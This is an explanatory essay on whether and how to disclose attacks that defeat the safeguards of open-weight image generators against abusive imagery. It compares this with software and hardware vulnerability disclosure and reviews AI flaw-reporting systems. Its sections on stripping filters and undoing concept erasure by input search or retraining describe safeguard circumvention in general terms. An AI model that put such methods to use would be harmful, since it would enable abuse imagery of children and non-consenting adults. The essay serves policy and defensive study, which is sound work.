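# Disclosing attacks on the safeguards of open image generators

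## What are the safeguards in open image generators, and what does an attack on them do?

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces a picture from a written description. Since 2022 the best ones have made pictures that can pass for photographs. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish their models, so anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and change them. Artists, companies and researchers use these open models for ordinary work. Some people use them to make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, and developers try to prevent this with safeguards. Researchers test the safeguards and regularly break them. They then have to decide how much of their work to publish and whom to tell first.

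### How the models work

Most open image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a very large number of captioned images in small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and train the model to undo the steps. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, gives the usual notation. The model is a function $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)$ that estimates the noise in $x_t$, an image that is still partly noise. Here $t$ is the step and $y$ is the written description, which a separate component called a text encoder has turned into numbers. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, $x_T$, and subtracts the estimated noise at each step $t = T, \dots, 1$ until a clean image $x_0$ is left. The description is an input at every step, so it steers the picture throughout the process.

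The remaining symbol, $\theta$, stands for the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned and all that anyone needs to run it. What the model has learned about faces, trees or oil paint is spread across these same numbers, so nobody can remove a subject by deleting an entry from the file.

Downloading a model means getting a copy of that file, usually with software that runs the loop just described. People who have a copy can use it without an account or a connection to the developer, and the developer doesn't see what they make. They can also train the model further on other images. This either changes the weights or produces an adapter, a small add-on file (usually a LoRA) that changes what the model generates. Such models are called "open-weight", but they are not necessarily open source. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, according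 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

### What the safeguards are meant to prevent

Two kinds of image matter here. The first is child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as content that depicts sexually explicit conduct involving children. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) adopts a US government definition, under which a child is anyone younger than 18. The term covers records of real abuse, altered photographs of real children, and images generated entirely by a model.

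Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual imagery of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud and coercion. Under the Act, agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication. The Act calls the AI-made version a "digital forgery", which it defines as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. This is narrower than the everyday meaning because it excludes obvious fakes, which can still humiliate the person they show.

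CSAM can usually be recognized from the picture itself, although age can be hard to judge in a synthetic image. With intimate images of adults, the picture does not show what is wrong. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observed in a 2024 report on synthetic content that consent defines this category and can rarely be determined from the image. Because filters cannot detect missing consent, developers have to target something visible, such as nudity, and so they also block images to which nobody objects.

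### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can put a safeguard in the software around the model, in the weights, or in the training data. For an open model, it matters how much control someone who downloads a copy has over each of these.

The software safeguards are filters. One checks the written description before the model runs, and another checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A hosted service runs both on the developer's machine, so a user has to get past them, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them. Kumar and colleagues rule out this kind of filtering for open models for that reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also says that users can trivially disable external filters. Filters still do some good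 when a business runs an open model for its customers and leaves them switched on, but they do almost nothing to stop a person who wants abusive images and has a copy at home.

A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by training or editing the finished model so that it no longer produces images of a certain subject. Every copy of the model then includes the safeguard. Anyone with a copy can change the weights too, but this takes data, computing power and some knowledge, while removing a filter takes almost none of these.

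The training data is the only part that the user cannot change, because the developer chose the images before the model existed. A model trained without sexual images has little knowledge of them to recover, so the user has to teach it the subject. Bengio and colleagues call careful filtering of the data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". The best controlled evidence for this comes from a language model. Removing text about biological hazards from its training data made it over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than safeguards added after training did. It is not yet clear which subjects this result holds for.

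The evidence for images is more circumstantial. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared three generations of one developer's open image model. The developer trained the first on largely unfiltered web images, filtered out adult content for the second, and appears to have reversed this for the third after users complained. On one large sharing site, searches for sexual images returned 128 results for the second generation, compared with more than 179,000 for the first and 300,000 for the third. These counts include lawful adult images as well as abusive ones. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may explain part of the gap, though a difference of three orders of magnitude is hard to explain by taste.

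Filters can miss harmful images. In 2023 the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported known abuse images in a public dataset that developers had used for training, although NIST notes that the dataset's compilers had tried to remove explicit content. Nobody could easily clean or withdraw the dataset, because no central authority held the images. NIST also warns that deleting every abuse image would not be enough, since a model can combine things it learned from separate harmless or lawful pictures.

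That last problem has led some people to propose removing images of children from the training data altogether. A team led by Ana-Maria Cretu of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested the idea by evaluating more than twenty automated methods for finding such images, then training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. To stay within the law, the team used pictures of children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abusive content. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) reports that the methods found about 94% of the images with children in them, which leaves a great many in a dataset of billions. Getting the target picture out of a filtered model took at most about ten extra attempts. One side effect was that the filtered models drew noticeably older women when asked for a mother.

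Cretu's team concludes in its paper that such filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models", because further training can put a subject back even if the filter was perfect. This conflicts with Bengio and colleagues less than it seems to, because the two groups are mostly answering different questions. Cretu's team filtered out images of children but not sexual content, and asked whether a determined person could still succeed. Bengio and colleagues ask which safeguard is hardest to undo. A filter that cannot stop a determined person can still deter many people who would not go to the trouble, which is roughly what the search counts suggest.

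### Why concept removal hides more than it deletes

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have put a lot of work into repairing finished ones. Concept removal, which many papers call concept erasure, is further training or editing meant to make a finished model unable to depict a given subject but still able to draw everything else. Researchers usually test this by asking the edited model for the subject and checking whether it draws something else.

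*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains why that check is weak. It distinguishes two things an edit may have done to the model. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the description steers the picture. In the formula above, a $y$ that names the subject now leads the denoising somewhere else, but the ability to draw the subject is still in $\theta$. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the subject unlikely to appear, whatever method the user tries. Both kinds of edit pass the usual check, but the model loses much of its ability to draw the subject only in the second.

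Lu and colleagues tested everyday objects and art styles, not abusive content, and found that several well-known methods came closer to avoiding a subject than to removing it. After the two most thorough removals, a classifier recognised unrelated subjects in only about 52% of the pictures meant to show them, compared with 70% to 75% after lighter edits. Subjects share visual features, so removing one damages others. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that attributes leaked between the objects in a picture more after erasure than before. Erasing a broad subject piece by piece worked better in that study than erasing it all at once, so a subject evidently involves more than its name. Developers who want people to use their model have good reason to choose a lighter edit, even though it leaves more of the subject behind.

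An attack on concept removal exploits the knowledge of the subject that remains in the model after the edit. Some attacks find an input that still makes the edited model produce the subject, and others retrain the weights until the model produces it again. Both kinds of attack mostly restore an ability that the model had before the edit. If the model's training data was well filtered, the attacker instead has to supply the knowledge that the model lacks.

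In 2024 NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reported that its researchers had circumvented seven recent concept-removal methods. Defences have improved since then, but not enough to overturn that finding. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) still describes earlier methods as letting removed subjects come back, and proposes removing them more faithfully by using example images as well as words. Kamachee and colleagues judge most current methods brittle, but also describe a newer group that resists retraining for longer, including one method that left the model able to learn harmless images normally. Bengio and colleagues, writing in July 2026, call robustness a persistent challenge, and report that fairly short retraining has defeated even methods designed to resist tampering when outside teams tested them.

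*Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes Black Forest Labs' open-weight model family, which has safeguards in all three places. Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm to try nearly 4,000 prompts on its models and on competitors'. The company reports that training after the main run cut successful attempts by 77% to 98%, and that its models had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other leading open models. This is a real gain against people who use the models unmodified. The company acknowledges that the evaluation did not measure what happens once someone modifies the weights, which is the harder test for an open model. It expects modification to be more difficult than with other models, which is plausible but has not yet been measured.

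### What a researcher could release

A study that breaks a safeguard produces several things that its authors could publish or hold back. One can rank these research artefacts by how directly someone else could use them:

1. **The bare finding.** A statement that a certain safeguard failed, perhaps with a success rate. Readers learn that an attack exists and have to work out the rest.
2. **A description of the method.** This can be anything from a sentence about the general idea to an account that a specialist could rebuild. Most people could not turn even the fuller version into a working attack.
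3. **Code.** The specialist's work is already done. The user still needs a suitable computer and enough skill to run it.
4. **Prompts.** These are the inputs that got past the safeguard. Anyone who has the model can type them in.
5. **Altered weights.** A model, or an adapter for one, with the safeguard already undone. The user only has to run it.

The ranking resembles the *International AI Safety Report*'s scale for models, which runs from fully closed to fully open. The ranking measures how much work is left to the user, which is not quite the same as how much harm a release could do. A prompt is easier to use than code, but it may fail on the next version of the model, while code may produce new prompts for future models. The ranking also doesn't determine who gets the artefact, since researchers can share code with a few people they have vetted and publish only the finding.

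### Copies that nobody can recall

If researchers report an attack on a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repair it there for every user at once. With open weights, the developer can filter the data better or remove the subject more thoroughly in the next model, but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Developers can offer an update but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the abusive images has no reason to. Model hosts, the websites that store models for others to download, can take a file down, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A takedown does not affect copies on private disks or copies uploaded elsewhere. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed time, can therefore protect the next release,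 but existing copies are still as vulnerable when the attack is published as they were before.

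## How does disclosure work in software security, and what does it assume?

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where software companies and the people who find flaws have argued for decades about who should be told of a flaw, and when. Locksmiths had a similar argument in the 19th century about whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade or tell the public.

### From a worm to a 90-day deadline

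In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. The CERT Coordination Center opened the same month at the direction of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The centre works privately with makers of faulty software and then publishes a notice, usually together with the maker's own. If the maker refuses to act or never answers, the centre typically publishes 45 days after it first tried to make contact.

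Many researchers thought that reporting flaws privately made it too easy for software makers to do nothing, so they posted the flaws on Bugtraq, a public mailing list. In July 2002, Len Rose started another list, Full Disclosure, because many people felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse. Full disclosure is also the name for the policy of publishing a flaw in detail as early as possible, so that potential victims know as much as attackers do.

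Software makers disliked full disclosure. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes an essay by Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, who called the practice "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to keep the details to themselves. Coordinated disclosure grew out of that essay, at first under the name "responsible disclosure". Microsoft eventually dropped that name, which suggested that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible.

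A finder who agrees to wait for a fix sets a deadline in case the maker never finishes it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, publishes 90 days after telling the maker, or sooner if the fix comes out sooner. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, a common limit is seven days, because silence no longer keeps it secret from them. These limits are conventions, and some finders wait longer. Dan Kaminsky waited five months to disclose a flaw in the system that translates web addresses, and the finders of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, waited seven months.

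### The steps of a coordinated disclosure

Disclosure starts when the finder privately sends the maker a report that describes the flaw and usually includes a demonstration that it is real. Makers need the demonstration because so many reports are wrong. PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, has a small security team that has published 15 flaws since July 2026. In that time it also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, links the growing number of reports to AI-assisted research.

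In the next step, acknowledgement, someone on the maker's side reads the report, tries to reproduce the flaw and tells the finder whether the team accepts it. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes volunteers and contractors doing this in limited time, and sympathises with finders who check for news every morning for three weeks. The finder and maker also have to agree on a publication date, either at this stage or once they know how hard the repair will be.

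The maker then writes the fix and checks that it does not break other programs. For widely used software, the maker may also send the fix early to distributors, companies that package the software for their own customers. The distributors accept an embargo, a promise to release nothing before the agreed date.

Before publication, the flaw also needs a public identifier so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw. The maker or another authorised body reserves a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). It can be a while before outsiders learn what the number refers to. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log from a company that watches the internet for attacks, shows that PHP reserved two numbers on 12 October and published them on 21 October.

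On publication day, the maker releases the fix and a notice, and the finder may add a fuller account. Users are protected only once they install the fix. Until then, publication has if anything made them less safe, because an attacker can learn about the flaw from the notice or by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

### The argument over full disclosure

The best-known case for publishing everything is a 2007 essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. Schneier argues that a flaw is largely an externality for a software company, because the cost of a break-in falls on the customer. The company therefore treats flaws as a public relations problem, and customers who want fixes have to make that problem worse.

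Schneier supports this with a short history. Researchers first reported flaws to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without releasing the details, but companies called the flaws "theoretical" and still did nothing. Companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published complete details. This is one participant's account and has no figures, but the middle stage is relevant to deciding what to release about an image generator. The safest thing to publish is the finding that an attack works, without the details, but in Schneier's account this was also the easiest kind of claim for companies to deny.

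Schneier's essay calls coordinated disclosure a good idea that works only because of the threat of publication. A year earlier, Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) had made much the same point in response to Schneier's claim that only full disclosure forces companies to act. It argued that the threat of publication forces them to act, because of the effect publication would have on their customers. This correction is useful because, if the threat is enough, a finder can usually withhold the details from the public and lose little by it, provided that the maker has customers who would mind.

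The case against disclosure is that attackers read the notices too, and can often act on them sooner than ordinary users, who can do little with the details of a flaw until a fix arrives. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* argues that many companies would hide flaws if nobody published them, but it also tells supporters of full disclosure to admit that the practice helps unskilled attackers break into ordinary people's computers. It notes that ready-made tools had cut the time from a notice to a working attack from months to days or hours. A Bugtraq post by smcalearney (2007), *seeking comments on disclosure articles*, summarizes the harsher view of security expert Marcus Ranum that disclosure is a marketing ploy that has mainly fostered a "grey-market economy in exploits".

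Much of the case for secrecy depends on attackers not finding the flaw by themselves. That seems unsafe to assume in 2026. The security firm Calif reported a critical flaw in PHP on 11 August, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz also reported it to the PHP Foundation on 24 August. All three were trying to help, but if they could find the same flaw within two weeks, a hostile team could plausibly find it too.

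Schneier has also offered a picture that puts both sides on one graph, the "window of exposure", which Kaedrin, a personal website, summarises. The curve is the risk from a flaw over time, and the aim is to make the area under it as small as possible. A simplified version fits in one line. Let $A(t)$ be the number of people able to exploit the flaw at time $t$, and $U(t)$ the number of systems still without the fix. Total exposure is then roughly proportional to

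$$E = \int A(t)\,U(t)\,dt.$$

Publication raises $A$, especially once somebody releases an automatic attack tool. It also lowers $U$, because it pushes the maker to release a fix sooner and gives users a reason to install it. $U$ never reaches zero, because some people never install fixes. Culp and Schneier can both accept the formula, but they disagree about how strongly publication affects each term.

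### How quickly attackers and makers react

Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. In March 2026 the security firm Sansec published detailed research on a flaw in Magento, software for online shops, and MacDonald's *Magento PolyShell* (2026) reports attacks on real sites within hours. In July Searchlight Cyber disclosed a flaw in WordPress, which runs a great many websites. Holding back the details gave WordPress users very little extra time, because other people's attack tools were public within hours, before the full account of the method appeared (Elastic, *wp2shell hits WordPress*, 2026).

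Defenders also used these publications. MacDonald credits the detail Sansec published with letting others respond quickly, and used it to write rules that block the attack on unpatched servers. So part of the benefit of disclosure comes from third parties who neither make nor use the software.

These two cases can't establish a general rate of attacks after disclosure. They are famous because attackers quickly exploited the flaws, and a flaw that nobody exploited would not get a write-up. Neither case has a comparison group, so we can't know how many break-ins would have happened in July 2026 if the WordPress flaw had stayed secret. It is also hard to count the attackers capable of exploiting a flaw. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, cites research by the firm Root Evidence suggesting that attack code on public sites is a poor guide to whether criminals have a working attack.

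PHP offers a rough before-and-after comparison of the speed of fixes. A developer found the first signs of the August flaw in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes on many outside developers, and nobody knew of a practical way to exploit the flaw. The security team needed consensus to decide and could not reach it, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation now calls this delay "a structural failure". After 11 August 2026 the fix became the top priority, and it came out 71 days later.

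This is what we would expect from Schneier's essay, since the maker left a known flaw unfixed while nobody outside was asking about it and moved quickly once outsiders were. But the August reports also proved that the flaw was critical, which the team had not known in 2024, and the foundation had since hired people to work on security. We therefore can't tell from this case how much of the 71 days to credit to the prospect of publication.

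### PHP in October 2026

Security researchers call the August flaw and a related one PHP2Shell. Together they let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation says the coordinated disclosure worked well until two days before the planned release, and then several parties broke it within about a day.

On 20 October, at around 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began circulating online. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a forum user had broken the embargo without knowing there was one. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, adds that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the foundation says they sped up others' attempts to build an attack. Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a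 distributor with an advance copy of the fix, shipped it to its own customers. The foundation protested that any attacker could now reverse-engineer the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks already under way had justified acting early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds that those reports don't hold up and calls the decision wrong. They disagree partly about facts that are still unclear. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, before the leak, while GreyNoise saw nothing related until the morning of 21 October. If the earlier date is right, attackers knew about the vulnerability before anyone broke the embargo.

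PHP released the fix on 21 October, a day ahead of plan, but attacks had already begun. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), using data from the company's own network of protected servers, records a first blocked attempt at 10:37 UTC that day, more than three hours before the fix. CrowdSec blocked 17 internet addresses before the CVE entries were public and had seen 1,187 by the evening of 25 October.

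Few of the attempts succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries by 26 October, but that the only confirmed successes were against decoy servers a researcher had set up to be easy to break. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with links to the US government. By then, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its own sensors and two successes, both from a single address.

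Luck helped, because the flaws are hard to exploit reliably. It also helped that Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, did not release their working attacks. The versions that anyone could download did not work, as far as Sanabria could tell on 26 October. The embargo had depended on every distributor, researcher and bystander who knew about the flaws, and it failed, but only two firms had to keep working attack code private, and they did so through the days when most servers were still exposed.

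Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. By December, Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted. We can't tell from the low number of break-ins, because there would have been few whether the alarm was needless or successful.

Installing a fix is the slow part of the process. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with one of the engineers who worked on the fixes, discusses why a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server than an update takes to reach a browser. Greig reports that one analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions so old that PHP no longer repairs them. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get the fix.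 On 19 November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from the October repair, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

### What the practice takes for granted

Despite the mishaps, telling PHP's developers first was clearly right, because of several facts about software so ordinary that people in the field seldom state them.

Disclosure in software security assumes that there is someone to report a flaw to. PHP, for example, has a security team with an address for reports, and the team controls the official version of the code. The developers of the best-known image generators are just as easy to find, but the maker of an altered copy may be an anonymous person who uploaded a file once, and may have removed the safeguard on purpose.

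Disclosure in software security assumes that a fix is possible. The stalled work of 2024 shows that this can be in doubt even for ordinary software, but programmers could eventually find the faulty lines in PHP and rewrite them without breaking its other functions. When concept removal fails in an image generator, there are no faulty lines to rewrite, because the model draws the subject with the same weights it uses to draw everything else.

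Disclosure in software security assumes that users will install the fix, or at least have no reason not to. Half of the vulnerable PHP systems may stay vulnerable through neglect, because nobody maintains the server or an old program needs the old version. More prominent warnings, easier updates and hosting companies that install the updates themselves can each reduce the number of vulnerable systems.

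All of this assumes that the flaw harms the person who has the software. The owner of a website does not want strangers running commands on it. The flaw may also harm others, such as customers whose data leak, but the owner still loses and therefore wants the fix. Schneier's mechanism depends on this assumption. Publication frightens customers, who then pressure the maker into repairing the product.

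In abusive image generation, the user is the offender and the victim is the child or adult in the picture. The victim does not have the software and can't install anything on the offender's computer. Someone who wants such images sees the safeguard as a defect that a published attack fixes. Some users of open models do want working safeguards, such as a company that offers a model to the public and would face scandal or prosecution over its output. These users will install an improved version, and a developer has reason to listen to them, but they are not the people making the abusive images.

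In the formula for exposure, $A$ counts attackers and $U$ counts unfixed machines. With PHP, those machines belong to other people, so disclosure can succeed by getting the owners to act before the attackers do. With a downloaded image generator, the attacker owns the unfixed machine. Publication can still raise $A$, but the warning that would normally lower $U$ goes to someone who wants the machine to stay unfixed.

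## What can disclosure achieve when released weights cannot be patched?

Makers of physical products faced this problem before AI developers did. A chip in a plastic card or a car key can't download a fix, so a flaw in it usually lasts as long as the card or the car. A Dutch court in 2008 and an English court in 2013 reached opposite decisions about whether such flaws could be published.

### Two chips with no fix

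MIFARE Classic was a chip used in public transport cards in London and the Netherlands, and in passes for government buildings. In March 2008 a team led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University Nijmegen demonstrated serious weaknesses in it. According to a press release from Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), the university immediately and confidentially told the Dutch government and NXP, the chip's manufacturer. It sent NXP the paper in June and planned to publish it at a conference in October.

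In July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid the paper's publication, objecting that some customers would need years to change their systems. The university had offered to let an arbitrator set the publication date, but NXP declined, the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported. Yet even NXP saw a large difference between a description and a working tool. It told Out-Law, a law firm's news service, that an attacker who knew the chip's algorithm would still need considerable expertise, whereas publicly available attack software would make attacks easy.

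The judge refused the injunction on 18 July, partly on the grounds that the public should be able to learn about a product's shortcomings and act on them. *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands*, a 2008 report by The Next Web, quotes the court as blaming the damage on "the production and sale of a chip" rather than on the article.

The details therefore stayed secret for about seven months. NXP brought out a new version of the chip, but as the legal news site Mondaq pointed out, it came too late for the millions already in use. The organisations that ran the card systems could not repair the old cards, but they still controlled the gates and doors the cards opened. NXP gave them confidential advice on detecting tampered cards, and the Dutch parliament, whose passes contained the chip, had armed guards outside.

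The second case involved Megamos Crypto, an immobiliser that stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. Communications of the ACM (2013) traces its supply chain: Thales designed the algorithm, EM Microelectronic put it on a chip, Delphi built the immobiliser, and Volkswagen and other carmakers installed it in millions of cars. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege told EM about a serious weakness in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper. The usual notice for hardware was six months. EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only in late May 2013.

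Volkswagen asked the authors to cut part of their paper, and they refused, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. On 25 June the High Court granted a temporary injunction. The judge recognised the value of academic free speech but put "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" ahead of it. Verdult spoke at the conference that August without discussing the flaw.

The security company Bitdefender reports that the paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence missing. According to Insurance Journal's *VW’s Keyless Entry Systems Vulnerable to Hacking* (2016), the missing detail would have let thieves work out how to carry out an attack. The conference's organisers still called the work "important and relevant" (King and Henderson, 2015, *Message from the 22nd USENIX Security Symposium Program Chair*), so two years had not made it obsolete.

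The delay seems to have helped new cars more than old ones. The Independent reported that a repair would need new parts in both the key and the car, and that the researchers believed manufacturers had changed some new models. The injunction may also have kept little secret, because the researchers said the algorithm had been available online since 2009. None of these accounts compares car thefts before and after publication, so we can't tell how many thefts, if any, the two-year delay prevented.

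We don't know whether Volkswagen would have accepted the one-sentence cut in 2013. If it would have, the long ban on the rest of the paper achieved very little. An academic closely involved in the case told Computable that he could live with the change but regretted the lost time and money, and that the affair did not encourage people to report flaws only to a manufacturer.

Publication can also help the owners of a product that nobody can repair. In 2016 researchers disclosed a flaw in Volkswagen's remote keys and thought the keys were unlikely to be replaced soon. They advised owners to lock their cars with the physical key and leave nothing valuable inside (Fortune, 2016). A car owner can follow that advice the same day, but there is no similar advice for a child whose photographs are already online.

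### What a three-month delay is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed at which vulnerable copies disappear. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a researcher privately reports an attack at time zero and publishes it $d$ months later. From then on, publication adds harm in proportion to the share of copies still exposed. If that share halves every $h$ months, the added harm over all later time is

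$$H(d)=k\int_d^\infty 2^{-t/h}\,dt=\frac{kh}{\ln 2}\,2^{-d/h},$$

where $k$ is the harm publication would add per month if every copy were exposed. Waiting $d$ months therefore avoids a fraction $1-2^{-d/h}$ of the harm that immediate publication would have added.

For ordinary software, suppose a fix is ready on the day of the report and exposure halves every 2 months. Delaying publication by 3 months then avoids $1-2^{-1.5}$, or about 65%, of the exposure that immediate publication would cause. For an image generator with no fix, suppose old copies fall out of use with a half-life of 24 months. The same delay then avoids $1-2^{-0.125}$, or about 8%, and avoiding 65% would take a delay of three years.

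Other assumptions change the result a good deal. In this table, one month with every copy exposed counts as 1.

| Invented assumption | Added exposure if published at once | If published after 3 months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix ready at once, exposure halves every 2 months | 2.9 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Fix takes 3 months, then exposure halves every 2 months | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| No fix, copies have a half-life of 6 months | 8.7 | 6.1 | 29% |
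| No fix, copies have a half-life of 24 months | 34.6 | 31.8 | 8% |
| No fix, nobody ever gives up a copy, counted over 5 years | 60 | 57 | 5% |
| Half-life of 24 months, and the chance that nobody else has published the attack halves every 6 months | 6.9 | 4.5 | 35% |

The percentages are a little misleading. In absolute terms, the delay prevents between 1.9 and 3 months of full exposure in every row, and it prevents more for the unfixable generator than for the software with a fix ready. The cases differ in how much harm is left when the paper appears. Most of the problem has gone for the software, but nearly all of it remains for the generator, where another three months of waiting would help almost as much as the first three did.

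This makes it hard to choose a date. Suppose publication also does some good, worth a steady $b$ per month, because developers and lawmakers learn from it. Waiting is worthwhile only while the monthly harm from publication would exceed $b$, which gives a best delay of

$$d^*=h\log_2(k/b),$$

or no delay at all if $k$ is smaller than $b$. If the harm starts at four times the good, the researcher should wait 4 months in the software case and 48 months in the case of the generator. If the good also fades as old copies disappear, harm and good stay in the same proportion, and the researcher should publish either immediately or never.

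For downloaded weights, what a researcher releases probably matters more than when. Reporting only that a safeguard fails may do more good than harm from the first day, while altered weights with the safeguard already undone may still be harmful on balance after four years. A standard 90-day wait would do little to change either judgement.

The half-life is the weakest part of the calculation, because offenders may keep old models longer than other users. This is especially likely if they shun better-filtered models, as Kamachee and colleagues' search counts suggest. If so, statistics on ordinary users would make the delay look more effective than it is. The example of car keys is also discouraging. NXP introduced another chip for car keys in 1998 and carmakers began replacing it in 2006, but researchers were still publishing attacks on older car models that used it in 2016.

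The formula also assumes that nobody acts on the private report. If a model host used the three months to take down files, and this removed a fifth of the exposure, the added harm would fall by about 27% instead of 8%. So most of the benefit of a delay may come from what other people do during it.

### Who can act on a private report

A developer can use a report of an attack only for its next model, so the report's value depends on when it arrives. Before training starts, the developer can still change which images go into the training data. After training, it can only edit the finished weights or postpone the release, and after the release it can use the report only for the following model. A fixed notice period doesn't account for this schedule, so a researcher would do better to ask when the next model is due.

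Model hosts can act sooner by removing a file, attaching a warning or making people identify themselves before downloading it. Taking down a popular base model would inconvenience many lawful users, so a host may reasonably refuse. A host can much more easily justify removing an altered version or an adapter whose main purpose is to undo a safeguard, and a private report can help the host recognise such files.

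Like the transport companies, businesses that run an open model for their customers may be unable to repair the model, but they control the software around it. If an attack relies on a special input, they can block that input before the paper comes out. If it relies on retraining the weights, most of them have nothing to fix, because their customers cannot change the weights. Services that let customers add their own adapters are the exception.

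These businesses are hard to find, since anyone can start such a service without telling the developer. In the Megamos case the chain had only a few companies, and the news still took six months to get from the chipmaker to Volkswagen. A researcher who tells only the developer of an image model can't count on the report reaching anyone else. It is also hard to say how urgent the report is, because with open weights the deployment is nearly always unknown. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have asked how to judge the severity of a safeguard bypass when the deployment is unknown, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

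Hotlines and police can get abusive pictures taken down, identify children and investigate offenders, including those who use private copies of a model that no developer or host can reach. They can't repair a model, and a general finding about a safeguard gives them no picture to remove or suspect to pursue, though it may warn them of future abuse.

When a report involves illegal material, the only safe recipients are bodies like the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) passes on advice from child-safety organisations that evidence such as prompts or generated images should go to these bodies. Sending this evidence to a developer could itself be a crime.

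### Reporting systems for AI flaws

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for receiving reports and only 18% mentioned AI-specific risks in their policies. Among companies that build models, 8% lacked a channel. But the policies often excluded the kind of failure at issue here. Only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards, and 45% accepted reports of harmful outputs, even though most of the real incidents in the study's comparison concerned harmful content.

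The sample came from a market research firm's lists of AI products, so it covers commercial companies with reputations to protect. It leaves out anonymous uploaders of altered models, who are presumably even harder to reach.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and others proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith testers and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone it concerns. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends the same arrangement and suggests that the centre tag each report so that organisations can subscribe to the tags relevant to them. Meta, for example, could subscribe to the tag for Llama 3.3, its open-weight language model.

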